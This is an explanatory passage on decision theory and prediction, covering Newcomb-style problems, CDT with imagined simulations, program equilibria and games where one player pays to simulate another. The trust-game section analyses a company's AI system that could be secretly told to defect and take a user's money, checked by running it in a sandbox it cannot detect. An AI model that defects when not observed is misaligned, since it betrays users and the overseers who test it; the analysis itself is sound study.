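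If he has to do the same thing at both exits, he can never get home, and his best plan is to keep driving. He can do better by randomising separately at each exit, and driving on with probability 2/3 gives him an average payoff of 4/3. Tossing a coin before he sets out and doing the same thing at both exits would not help, since that only mixes the two poor plans.

Suppose he reaches an exit while following the 2/3 plan. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so three fifths of the exits he reaches are first exits. Piccione and Rubinstein call a belief of 3/5 that he is at the first exit consistent with his plan, and it is the same as thirding. He has learned nothing he did not expect, yet if he reconsiders the whole plan with this belief, he will want to drive on with probability 1/3 instead, which Piccione and Rubinstein call a paradox.

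They also show how to avoid it. The driver can treat himself at each exit as a separate decision-maker, who chooses only for that exit and assumes the other follows the plan. Driving past the first exit is then worth 2 more than leaving, because he will probably stop at the motel but may get home. Driving past the second is worth 3 less than leaving. The expected gain from driving on is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry maintain that there was never a paradox, only a difference between what matters when planning and what matters when acting.

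Piccione and Rubinstein proved in general that CDT with thirding permits the ex ante optimal policy if everyone whose choice matters is an exact copy of you, or you at another moment. CDT "permits" a policy if you would have no reason to depart from it on any single occasion, given that you expect to follow it on the others. Cooper and colleagues also report a 2022 result by Oesterheld and Conitzer that the permitted policies are exactly those for which a small shift in your probabilities towards any act would not raise the ex ante payoff to first order.

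The best policy always passes this test, but others may pass too. Against the three-simulation predictor, always taking both boxes passes because raising p slightly from zero loses more from the transparent box than it gains from the opaque one. The payoff increases only if you raise p much further.

### Twins who do not simulate each other

These results require actual copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask whether an agent who follows CDT can also apply the results when another party's behaviour depends on the agent's in some other way, by treating that dependence as if it came from simulations.

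They describe the connection with a dependence function, F, which gives the probability of each prediction from the probabilities with which you choose each act. For Aaronson's rule, F(p) = p. For a majority of three simulations, F(p) = 3p² − 2p³, a shorter form of the formula for q. The function can also describe another person who merely tends to think as you do.

In their main example, Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have been caught robbing a bank, and each must decide whether to cooperate by refusing to testify against the other, or to defect by testifying. Theodora decides twice, because she takes a drug that makes her forget the first occasion. She counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea's payoffs are:

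| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Defecting gives Dorothea 2 more in either column. But the twins reason similarly, and Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora does not simulate anyone, but Dorothea can imagine that Theodora simulates her three times on each occasion, does what the majority did with probability 5/6, and does the opposite with probability 1/6. This matches the formula, which equals 1/6 + 2/3 × (3p² − 2p³), where 3p² − 2p³ is the probability that a majority of three simulations cooperate.

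This imaginary Theodora runs six simulations in all. Together with Dorothea herself, that makes seven people Dorothea might be, so thirding gives her a credence of 1/7 in being herself and 6/7 in being a simulation. If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises the probability that Theodora cooperates on that occasion by 2/3. This gains Dorothea 3 if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, which has probability F(p). The expected gain from cooperating is therefore

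6/7 × 2p(1 − p) × 2/3 × F(p) × 3 − 1/7 × 2.

Cooper and colleagues find that CDT permits three policies:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last of these is the ex ante optimum, so a follower of CDT can choose it. But CDT also permits the second, which is the worst policy. The payoff is at its minimum there, so a tiny change in either direction makes almost no difference to it. The imagined simulations thus make the best policy permissible under CDT without giving Dorothea a reason to prefer it to the other two.

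### Which kinds of dependence can be modelled

An exact model like Dorothea's exists only for some dependence functions. If a predictor runs a fixed number of simulations, the probability of any particular pattern of results is a product of the probabilities of the separate choices. F must therefore be a polynomial in those probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. When there are only two acts, this means that F must either be constant or stay strictly between 0 and 1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

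The function F(p) = 4p(1 − p) breaks this rule. A predictor with this function would always fill the opaque box for someone who tossed a fair coin, and never for someone certain to take both boxes. If it relied on simulations, it would have to leave the box empty whenever every run took both boxes, because that is the result it would always get for the person certain to take both. But every run of the coin-tosser would sometimes take both by chance, so the predictor would sometimes leave the box empty for the coin-tosser too.

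Cooper and colleagues show that simulations can approximate any continuous function F as closely as you like. The imagined predictor runs many simulations, finds the fraction that took one box, and applies F to that fraction. CDT permits the best policies in each of these approximate problems, and those policies approach the best policies in the real problem as the number of runs increases.

They apply this to another version of the twins' problem, in which a drug confuses Dorothea with probability 0.2. Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), which is not a polynomial in p. Always cooperating is the best policy, and with enough imagined simulations it is the only policy CDT permits.

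Approximation can also permit too many policies. If the approximating functions have tiny ripples, CDT might permit a policy at the top or bottom of every ripple. With suitably chosen ripples, any policy can be a limit of permitted ones. The ex ante optimum is still distinctive, because some sequence of permitted policies approaches the set of best policies whichever approximations you use.

If F is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere, the imagined simulations need only reproduce how F changes near the policy you expect to follow, because under CDT you consider only whether to depart from it. The number of simulations may then differ from one policy to another, although your policy does not cause the difference. CDT again permits the ex ante optimum.

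Cooper and colleagues' last method, Generalised Generalised Thirding, uses no simulations. You give each person or thing that depends on you a weight that reflects how strongly it responds to small changes in your policy. Your credence in being that person or thing is proportional to its weight times the number of times you expect it to act. In the version with the drug, they give the drugged Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and Theodora a weight of 2 for each of the two times she acts. Dorothea's credence in being herself is then 0.8/4.8, or 1/6, and cooperating is worth 1/6 more than defecting. For differentiable functions, this method permits exactly the same policies as the local simulations.

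### Where the method fails

Every reasonable version of this approach fails for some discontinuous functions. In Cooper and colleagues' counterexample, a predictor gives you a bottle of wine, which it has poisoned if there was any chance that you would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and leaving the bottle alone 0, so the best policy is never to drink.

Suppose you expect to follow that policy. If you are somehow part of the prediction, your choice makes no difference, because the real person will leave the wine alone whether or not it is poisoned. If you are the real person, the wine is safe, and drinking it gains you 1. So under CDT you should drink. You could avoid this conclusion only by being sure that you are not the real person, by denying that your choice would affect what the real person does, or by giving some credence to a situation your policy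 rules out, such as facing poisoned wine.

A jump in F does not always cause this trouble. Nozick's rule against randomising also makes F jump, since the box is full at p = 1 and empty at any lower p. But someone who expects to take one box, and who thinks they may be part of the prediction, can believe that taking both boxes in the prediction would leave the real box empty. CDT then permits them to take one box.

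The method also needs the real and simulated agents to randomise independently. Suppose you can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and a predictor has simulated you and put $3 in the box the simulation did not take. If the simulation took neither, the predictor chose a box at random. If you and the simulation randomise independently, taking a box at random gains you 50 cents on average. If your random choices always match, any box you take will be empty, so you should take neither. But if you expect to take neither, the $3 is equally likely to be in either box, and CDT recommends paying $1 for an even chance of getting it. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) had used such an offer to argue that followers of CDT would voluntarily lose money.

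### Whether the imagined simulations are only bookkeeping

When a predictor really runs three simulations, your credence of 1/4 in being the real person is based on that number, but Dorothea's credence of 1/7 isn't based on how many simulations are actually run. She could equally well suppose that Theodora runs a fourth simulation each time and ignores it, which would make eight simulations and lower her credence in being herself to 1/9. Cooper and colleagues prove that changes like this never affect which policies CDT permits. In the version with the drug, their local simulation model gives Dorothea a credence of 1/3 in being herself, while their choice of weights gives her 1/6, and both support cooperating. It would be odd for such different credences to be equally good if they were beliefs about who she is.

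Cooper and colleagues suggest that you treat a prediction bound to match your choice as a copy of yourself. This is reasonable if you accept functionalism and face a perfect predictor. The case for it is much weaker for Dorothea, because nothing about Theodora behaves exactly as Dorothea does. Even if Dorothea were certain to cooperate, Theodora would cooperate on each occasion with a probability of only 5/6.

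A predictor that can read a program's code might calculate the program's probabilities directly, without running it. Cooper and colleagues consider beliefs that would fit this case better, in which F is applied to your policy itself, with no imagined runs. They reject this approach because it rules out the ex ante optimum in one of their examples. That is a good reason to prefer imagined runs if you want CDT to permit the best policy, but it is not evidence that you might be one of those runs.

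Their definitions would also let the method apply to cases where almost nobody would accept the beliefs it produces. Something can count as depending on you if your policy is evidence about its state. In Neal's version of the smoking lesion, where the lesion affects how people make decisions, Susan's policy is evidence about whether she has it. Under the method, she would therefore have some credence that she is her own lesion. If the correlation were strong enough, CDT would then advise her not to smoke, which is the advice causalists object to in EDT.

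The imagined simulations are therefore best seen as a way to convert a correlation that EDT would use directly into a form that CDT can use, at least when the dependence comes from similarity or statistics. Conitzer's doubt that good payoffs can show which beliefs are correct applies here too. FDT recommends one-boxing without any beliefs about being simulated. A causalist who is sure that nobody has simulated them can accept all of these theorems and still take both boxes.

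## When the agent can also predict the predictor

If you know how the predictor works and what information it has about you, you may be able to repeat its calculation and learn the prediction before you choose. Whether the prediction can then be right depends on how you respond to it.

| Your rule | If the prediction is "one box" | If the prediction is "two boxes" | Predictions that would be right |
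|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one | Take one | Take one | "One box" |
| Always take both | Take both | Take both | "Two boxes" |
| Do as predicted | Take one | Take both | Either |
| Do the opposite | Take both | Take one | Neither |

No prediction can be right about someone who learns it and always does the opposite. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

### Doing the opposite

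Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes a "contrapredictive" person, who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between the options. This person knows all the information the predictor is using and has time to work out what follows from it. Suppose the information implied that they would take one box. They would work this out and take both, making the prediction false. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction at all.

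Keeping the prediction secret does not help the predictor, because the person can work it out. Choosing at random would also make the person hard to predict, but with n options the predictor would still guess right one time in n. If surprising the predictor is worth u, working out the prediction and defying it is therefore worth u/n more than randomising. However, with only two options, the person cannot defy both of two predictors who disagree.

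Scriven did not think this refuted determinism. In his view, something causes the person's choice, and we may be able to explain it afterwards, but determinism does not make every choice predictable. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, uses the paradox to argue against scientific determinism itself.

*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), by David Lewis and Jane Richardson, identifies a gap in Scriven's argument, which requires both the predictor and the chooser to finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that it was too slow, and if the chooser runs out of time, they never learn the prediction and so cannot defy it. But the predictor has to work out where the chooser's calculation will lead, and the chooser has to repeat the predictor's, so the more one of them calculates, the more the other has to. Scriven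 assumed that both could have enough time to finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

Suppose, for simplicity, that to finish its calculation each party must do at least one step more than the other can. If the predictor can do 1,000 steps and the chooser 999, the predictor finishes and is right. If the chooser can instead do 1,001, the predictor cannot finish. No pair of limits lets both finish. Better data would not change this, since Lewis and Richardson already allow both parties perfect knowledge and reliability.

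Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor, there could be a chooser it cannot predict. Nayakar and Srikanth describe one such chooser, a program that runs its predictor and does the opposite. But it does not follow that a single chooser could defeat every possible predictor, which is what Scriven wanted to show. A chooser who could calculate without limit might do so, but if the predictor were equally unlimited, neither would ever finish calculating. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

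The paradox therefore rules out a predictor that is right about everybody, including people who can repeat its calculation and are determined to defy it, but not a near-perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem. Someone in Neal's deliberation room has only pencil and paper, so they could not repeat a simulation of their own brain. They also have no financial reason to defy the prediction, because if they learn that the opaque box is empty, taking it alone gets them nothing.

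### A weak predictor and a strong agent

Wanting the money can be a disadvantage, however, if you can work out the prediction. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, now known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the predictor can read the agent's code but has little computing power. The agent has enough to run the predictor's whole program. It works out what it can about the boxes, then takes whichever option it can show to pay more. The predictor can reason about it as follows:

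1. The agent will work out the prediction before it chooses.
2. If it finds that the opaque box is full, it will compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both.
3. If it finds that the opaque box is empty, it will compare $1,000 with $0 and take both.
4. So it will take both boxes whatever it finds.

The predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The agent runs the predictor's program, learns this, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

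The predictor cannot simulate the agent, because the agent's calculation includes a complete run of the predictor's. The predictor is still right, because it only needs to establish that both possible results lead to the same choice, as with the program that tests a number for primality.

A weaker agent can do better. Suppose it cannot finish the predictor's calculation but knows that the predictor is reliable. It can reason that one-boxing goes with $1,000,000 and two-boxing with $1,000, so it can take one box. The predictor can follow this reasoning and fills the box. The stronger agent gets $999,000 less because of its extra computing power.

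This disadvantage does not affect followers of CDT, who take both boxes anyway. Like Cassandra's philosophy student, a follower of EDT who works out the prediction will also take both. Followers of EDT would therefore prefer not to work it out, just as they might refuse a free gene test in Pollock's example.

Vladimir Slepnev formalized the problem using programs that search for proofs. The agent searches proofs of any length in Peano arithmetic. It looks first for a proof that one of its acts would bring $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and it performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. The predictor searches only proofs up to a certain length, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are stronger than Peano arithmetic and imply that Peano arithmetic proves only truths about whole numbers.

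Because the predictor's search is finite, Peano arithmetic can trace every step and prove how the search ends. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both brings $1,001,000. If it is empty, the best the agent can prove is that taking both brings $1,000. The predictor needs its stronger axioms to be sure that the agent won't falsely prove that it can get more. With them, it can quickly prove that the agent will take both boxes.

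### Choosing a policy before computing the prediction

One remedy is for the agent to decide earlier. Demski proposed a version of this in "Policy Selection Solves Most Problems", a post listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page. The agent thinks briefly, uses its rough early beliefs to choose a policy for responding to whatever it learns later, and then follows that policy. When it chooses, it does not know the prediction, but it may already expect one-boxing agents to find full boxes. It can therefore decide to take one box whatever it later computes, and the predictor fills the box.

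It is hard for the agent to know how long to think before choosing its policy. Suppose it always chooses after a million steps of calculation. If the predictor's program takes two million steps, the agent will not have finished running it and can still choose well. If the program takes half a million, the agent may already know the prediction, and the original problem returns. But if the agent chooses much earlier, it may not yet know that the predictor is reliable, or even which policy is better. No single cut-off suits every predictor, and the agent can't find the right one for a particular predictor without first thinking about it.

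The policy also requires the agent to leave $1,000 behind after proving that the opaque box is full. People who reject FDT's advice in Bomb will object to this for the same reason.

Another approach changes what each side can prove. Suppose the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, while the agent searches only proofs of limited length but uses ZFC. The agent can then prove that it will take one box exactly when the predictor can prove that it will. From this it can prove that one-boxing brings $1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the money. However, this does not help an agent with more computing power than its predictor, because the predictor now has the unlimited search.

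You could also argue that the agent in Slepnev's model makes no mistake. The agent's axioms cannot prove that the predictor's stronger axioms are consistent, so the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable, and taking both boxes may be reasonable. Still, it is odd that the agent can prove that one-boxing would get it nothing, when an agent would have found $1,000,000 if the predictor could tell it was certain to one-box.

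### Two programs that run each other

If the predictor simulates the agent while the agent simulates the predictor, each simulation contains another, and neither finishes. The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma if each player submits a program that runs the other player's program and copies its choice. FairBots avoid this by searching for a proof that the other program will cooperate, instead of running it.

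A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. In the earliest cooperative example, each program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so an extra space in one player's code makes both defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a less fragile program. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and does whatever that program does.

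When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. But each has a chance ε of simply cooperating, which ends the chain, and every program in the chain then copies that choice. A chain contains 1/ε programs on average, or 100 if ε is 0.01. Let x be the probability that each program cooperates. Then

x = ε + (1 − ε)x,

and the only solution is x = 1. Without the ε step, the equation would be x = x, which any probability satisfies, and the programs would run forever. If they instead defected outright with probability ε, the equation would be x = (1 − ε)x, and they would always defect. The programs predict each other correctly in both cases, so accurate prediction alone does not lead to cooperation.

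Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 4 | 1 |

Suppose you submit a program that always defects against Oesterheld's. His program cooperates with probability ε, so you expect

4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε.

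You would have got 3 by cooperating, so defecting is no better as long as ε is at most 2/3. Defecting only some of the time does not help either. If you defect with probability y, you gain y from your own defections but lose 3(1 − ε)y because his program copies them, for a net loss of (2 − 3ε)y.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), he also doubts that anyone could prove things about many real programs, which is a reason to prefer simulation to FairBot's method.

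The two methods work together. If FairBot could prove that Oesterheld's program cooperates with it, FairBot would cooperate. Oesterheld's program would then cooperate too, either outright or by copying FairBot. By Löb's theorem, FairBot can therefore find such a proof, and both cooperate.

The same trick ends the regress in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent takes one box outright with probability ε, and otherwise runs the predictor's program and takes one box only if that program fills the opaque box. The predictor simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. Every chain of simulations then ends in one-boxing, so the agent always takes one box and gets $1,000,000. But it would get the same amount by one-boxing without simulating anything. Simulation is more useful in the prisoner's dilemma, where it protects a cooperative program from opponents who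 would take advantage of it.

### What simulation can and cannot enforce

Running the other program once is not always enough. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which you have $3 and can keep it or send it to another player. If you send it, it doubles to $6, and the other player can keep it all or return $4 to you.

Suppose your program simulates the other player's program once and sends the money if the simulated run is fair. If their program is greedy with probability g, the other player expects (1 − g)(2 + 4g) dollars. That is $2 if their program is always fair but $2.25 if it is greedy a quarter of the time, because the simulated run is often fair when the real run is greedy. If your program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both are fair, the other player expects (1 − g)²(2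 + 4g) dollars, which is highest when their program is always fair.

Games with three players are harder. If each program simulates both of the others, except with probability ε, one simulation can start two more, and those can start four. When ε is 0.1, the process has only a 1/9 chance of ending.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program set in advance how many levels of simulation to run. The program reads this number from a list of random numbers and gives the programs it simulates shortened versions of the list, so that they run fewer levels. If all the players' programs use the same list, they can sustain any combination of average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

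Without a shared list, some cooperative outcomes are impossible. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. The first pirate can try to grab 14. If the other two each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer cannot stop the grab.

Suppose the first pirate's program grabs with probability 3/4. Each of the other two programs independently detects a grab in its simulations at most 3/4 of the time, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then averages at least 10.75 pieces. If the others respond by grabbing instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66, because the first two grabbers in order get 14 each. Either way, grabbing pays better than cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs relying only on simulation cannot sustain the even split here, as long as they do not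 punish others by refusing to halt. They leave open exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain.

### Learning to predict a rational opponent

People usually can't read each other's code, so they have to learn from what others do. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young proved that perfectly rational players sometimes cannot learn to predict each other this way.

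In their example, A and B each put down a penny every day, showing heads or tails. If the pennies match, B buys A a treat, and if they don't, A buys B one. The kind of treat depends on which sides the pennies show, and neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

Suppose A expects B to play tails, and so plays tails. If B is also good at predicting, B foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Because A wants to match and B wants to mismatch, they can both predict correctly only if at least one of them randomises.

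But a rational player randomises only if both options are worth exactly the same to them. If B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127, B's tastes for the four treats must make heads and tails equally valuable to B at exactly that probability. If B's tastes could lie anywhere within a range, the probability of this is zero. So on any given day, at least one player is almost certainly predicting badly.

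This version assumes that players ignore how today's choice will affect later ones. Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead, whatever their initial beliefs and however they learn. In some games, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and the predicted probabilities are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

The result depends on players choosing one act for certain whenever it is even slightly better. If they randomised when two options were nearly equal, this argument would not apply. The result also covers only the players' own predictions. Foster and Young note that the overall frequencies of heads and tails may still settle into a regular pattern, which an observer could use. Newcomb's problem also differs from the penny game because being predictable can help the chooser. A one-boxer gets $1,000,000 if the predictor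 foresees that choice, while a player in the penny game loses if the other player foresees theirs.

### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

Randomness can also resolve the paradox of predictability. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a hypothetical device, called an oracle, that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. For example, you can ask whether the probability that a program takes one box is above some number. If the probability is exactly that number, the oracle may answer at random.

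A defiant program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of one-boxing is above one half, then do the opposite of what the answer suggests. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always takes both boxes, so the answer is false. If the oracle always answers no, the program always takes one box, so the answer is again false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program takes one box with probability exactly one half, and neither answer is false. Scriven's contrapredictive person would then be no harder to predict than someone tossing a coin.

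Fallenstein and colleagues use these oracles to define agents that follow CDT and treat other agents as ordinary parts of their environment. These agents can reason about each other without an infinite regress.

A later paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), applies the idea to learning. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if each initially gives some probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. This condition is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on their beliefs about the other's. The 2025 paper uses reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies that meets it in any game a computer could run.

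Players who know the rules and payoffs of a repeated game and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule then come close to equilibrium. This does not contradict Foster and Young, whose players do not know each other's payoffs. For unknown games, the paper instead proves convergence for players who use Thompson sampling: they pick a hypothesis at random according to its probability and act as if it were true. Unlike Foster and Young's players, they do not always choose the act with the highest expected payoff.

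The strategies are "limit-computable", so a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but in general nobody could tell when it had settled. All the players also need to consult the same oracle, and two companies that built their agents separately would have no obvious reason to use the same one.

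## Games in which one player can pay to simulate another

The predictors in earlier examples mostly make predictions for free and follow a fixed rule. A real predictor would have to decide whether a prediction was worth its price, and the person being predicted could gamble that the predictor would decide it wasn't. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do and then choose the best reply. They note that Newcomb's problem resembles one of these games, except that its predictor usually has no goals of its own.

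### A trust game

Alice has $100,000 in savings. A company called Bobble offers her an AI system that would manage the money and earn a profit of $50,000, to be split equally. But Bobble could secretly instruct the system to take everything. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
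| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If there is any chance that Alice will trust the AI, Bobble does better by having it defect. So in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone), Alice walks out and both get nothing.

Now suppose Bobble shares the AI's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in a sandbox and see what it will do. The AI either cannot tell that this is happening or cannot react to it. Let q be the probability that Bobble has told it to defect. In thousands of dollars, Alice expects:

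- from trusting blindly: 25(1 − q) − 100q
- from simulating, then trusting only if the AI cooperates: 25(1 − q) − 7

These are equal when q is 0.07. At that rate, simulating has a 7% chance of saving Alice from a $100,000 loss, so its expected benefit equals its cost. Bobble gets $25,000 if its AI cooperates, and $150,000 if its AI defects and Alice trusts it blindly. Bobble is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting when Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. In this equilibrium, Alice averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

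Bobble chooses the AI's instructions before Alice runs the code, so its choice causes what she sees. Bobble can account for that effect using causal decision theory (CDT), without having to consider whether it is in a simulation.

### What happens as simulation gets cheaper

If the simulation fee is c thousand dollars, Bobble's AI defects with probability c/100 and Alice gains an average of 25 − 1.25c thousand dollars. At a fee of $20,000 she gains nothing, and above that she never simulates. As the fee approaches zero, the probability of defection also approaches zero and Alice's average gain approaches $25,000.

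Alice simulates Bobble five times in six at any fee between zero and $20,000, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the fee does not affect Bobble's payoffs. When the fee falls, the only change is that Bobble defects less often.

The bad equilibrium also remains. If Alice expects the AI to defect at least 72% of the time, a $7,000 simulation isn't worth buying, so she walks out. If the simulation costs $1,000, the threshold is 96%. This equilibrium disappears only if someone pays Alice to simulate.

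Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove a more general result about games in which lack of trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the second player could commit to an action. With minor exceptions, cheap enough simulation gives these games a new equilibrium that is better for both players.

### When simulation does harm

In other games, cheap simulation can leave both players worse off. Suppose two people could start a business together that would earn each of them 100. The second person would keep their profit in an account with a four-letter password. The first could try to steal it, but there are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess means jail. Without simulation, they start the business and nobody steals. The first person would steal the money if they could cheaply simulate the second choosing a password. The second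 person would foresee this and refuse to start the business.

If one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can never help the player being simulated. But in some other games, it hurts the simulator. In the following game, the player who picks the row can simulate the one who picks the column, and the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
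| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always does better with Left, so the row player picks Down and gets 2. If the row player is going to simulate, the column player can pick Right, knowing that the reply will be Up. Like a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem, the column player then benefits from being predictable, getting 2 instead of 1. The row player gets 1 instead of 2, even though the simulation was free and voluntary.

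### Learning only the probabilities

So far, simulation has revealed the exact action the other player will take, but this may be impossible if that player chooses at random. Suppose a robot plays rock, paper, scissors using a physical random number generator. An exact copy would draw its own random numbers, so it would make the same move only a third of the time, and running it repeatedly would only show that the three moves are about equally likely.

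Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study simulations that reveal only the probabilities. In their version of the trust game, Bob sends a robot to deal with Alice. Each gets $20,000 if she trusts it and it cooperates, while if it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. Simulating costs $2,000. If Alice could learn the robot's actual action, there would be an equilibrium in which it defected 2% of the time, and she would average $17,600 and Bob $20,000. If she can learn only the probabilities, cooperation collapses:

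1. Suppose Bob's robot always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and if Alice simulated it, she would still trust it.
2. He can keep lowering the rate until it reaches 83.3%, where trusting the robot is worth nothing to her on average.
3. Paying $2,000 to find this out would leave her with a loss, so she does not simulate.
4. If she never simulates, Bob does best with a robot that always defects, so she walks out.

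Bob will set his robot's cooperation rate below 85%, the rate at which Alice would just recover her fee, because once she has paid it, she will trust any robot that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time.

The same problem arises whenever the simulated player sees the other's move before choosing, provided it never picks a response when another would be better for both players. But simulation can help if Alice has an option that the robot cannot detect. Suppose she can trust it partially, for example by secretly registering her business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks. She and Bob then each get $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and if it defects, she loses only $25,000, which Bob gains. She now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates more than 75/85 (about 88.2%) of the time. Bob wants full trust, so he has a reason not to let the robot cooperate less often than that.

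In the resulting equilibrium, Bob 92% of the time sends a robot that cooperates with probability 88.2%, and otherwise sends one that always defects. Alice simulates the robot 31% of the time and otherwise trusts it partially. She averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Alice's average is much less than she would get by learning the robot's actual action in the simpler game, but more than zero.

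### Which games benefit

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether letting one player pay to simulate the other adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than every existing one. An efficient method for deciding this would also solve a huge class of problems for which no efficient method is known. Their proof uses games in which simulation guarantees a good outcome, but the players might be able to reach an equally good one without it. Deciding whether they can is already known to be NP-hard.

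When simulation reveals exact actions, deciding whether it helps is also computationally hard in general. But if the fee for simulating is low and the payoffs contain no ties or other coincidences, a computer can quickly find all the equilibria.

Simulation that reveals only probabilities can help with partial trust. It can also help when players need to coordinate as well as trust each other. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer different projects, but neither can earn anything unless they both choose the same one. By simulating Bob's robot, Alice learns which project it will choose and how trustworthy it is. If a failure of trust within a project would be bad enough for Bob, simulation can create an equilibrium that is better for both players.

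Simulation that reveals only probabilities can also help when the simulated player needs privacy. In the password example, if the second person generated the password at random, this kind of simulation would not help the thief. In some games, therefore, both players benefit from simulation that reveals probabilities but not from simulation that reveals actions.

### Simulations that make mistakes

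A simulation can also be wrong about a player who does not randomise. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer leave unreliable simulation to future work, but you can see its effect by adding errors to their trust game. The simulation might miss a defection, or it might give a false alarm about an AI that will cooperate. With the fee still at $7,000, the cooperative equilibrium becomes:

| Errors | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
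|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 83% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| Misses 10% of defections | 7.8% | 93% | $15,280 | $25,000 |
| False alarms for 10% of cooperators | 9.3% | 85% | $13,410 | $22,880 |
| Both | 10.3% | 94% | $12,160 | $22,640 |

At these rates, false alarms do more damage because they make Alice reject an AI that would have earned money for both of them. They also keep free simulation from eliminating defection. If Alice were certain that Bobble's AI would cooperate, she would dismiss every bad result as a false alarm, and Bobble could then defect safely. With a 10% false-alarm rate, the AI defects about 2.4% of the time even when simulation is nearly free.

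However, if the simulation misses more than one defection in six, Bobble does better by defecting even if Alice always simulates, so Alice walks out whatever the fee. If both kinds of error are equally common, cooperation requires the simulation to be right more than 6/7 of the time, or about 86%. This is far above the 50.05% threshold in Newcomb's problem because an undetected defection earns Bobble six times as much as cooperating.

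Economists studied noisy prediction before anyone applied it to AI. In *Games with espionage* (2004), Solan and Yariv let one player buy unreliable information about the other's plans, and characterise all the possible equilibrium payoffs. In a related model by Halpern and Pass, each player has some chance of noticing if the other abandons a plan. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues describe this model as free but unreliable simulation by both players, and cite later work showing that it can increase cooperation.

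### Simulations that contain simulations

If two players simulate each other, they need some way to avoid an infinite regress. The programs in "When the agent can also predict the predictor" do this by occasionally cooperating without simulating the other player. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* proposes a shared device that shows both players a simulation of themselves in the situation they face.

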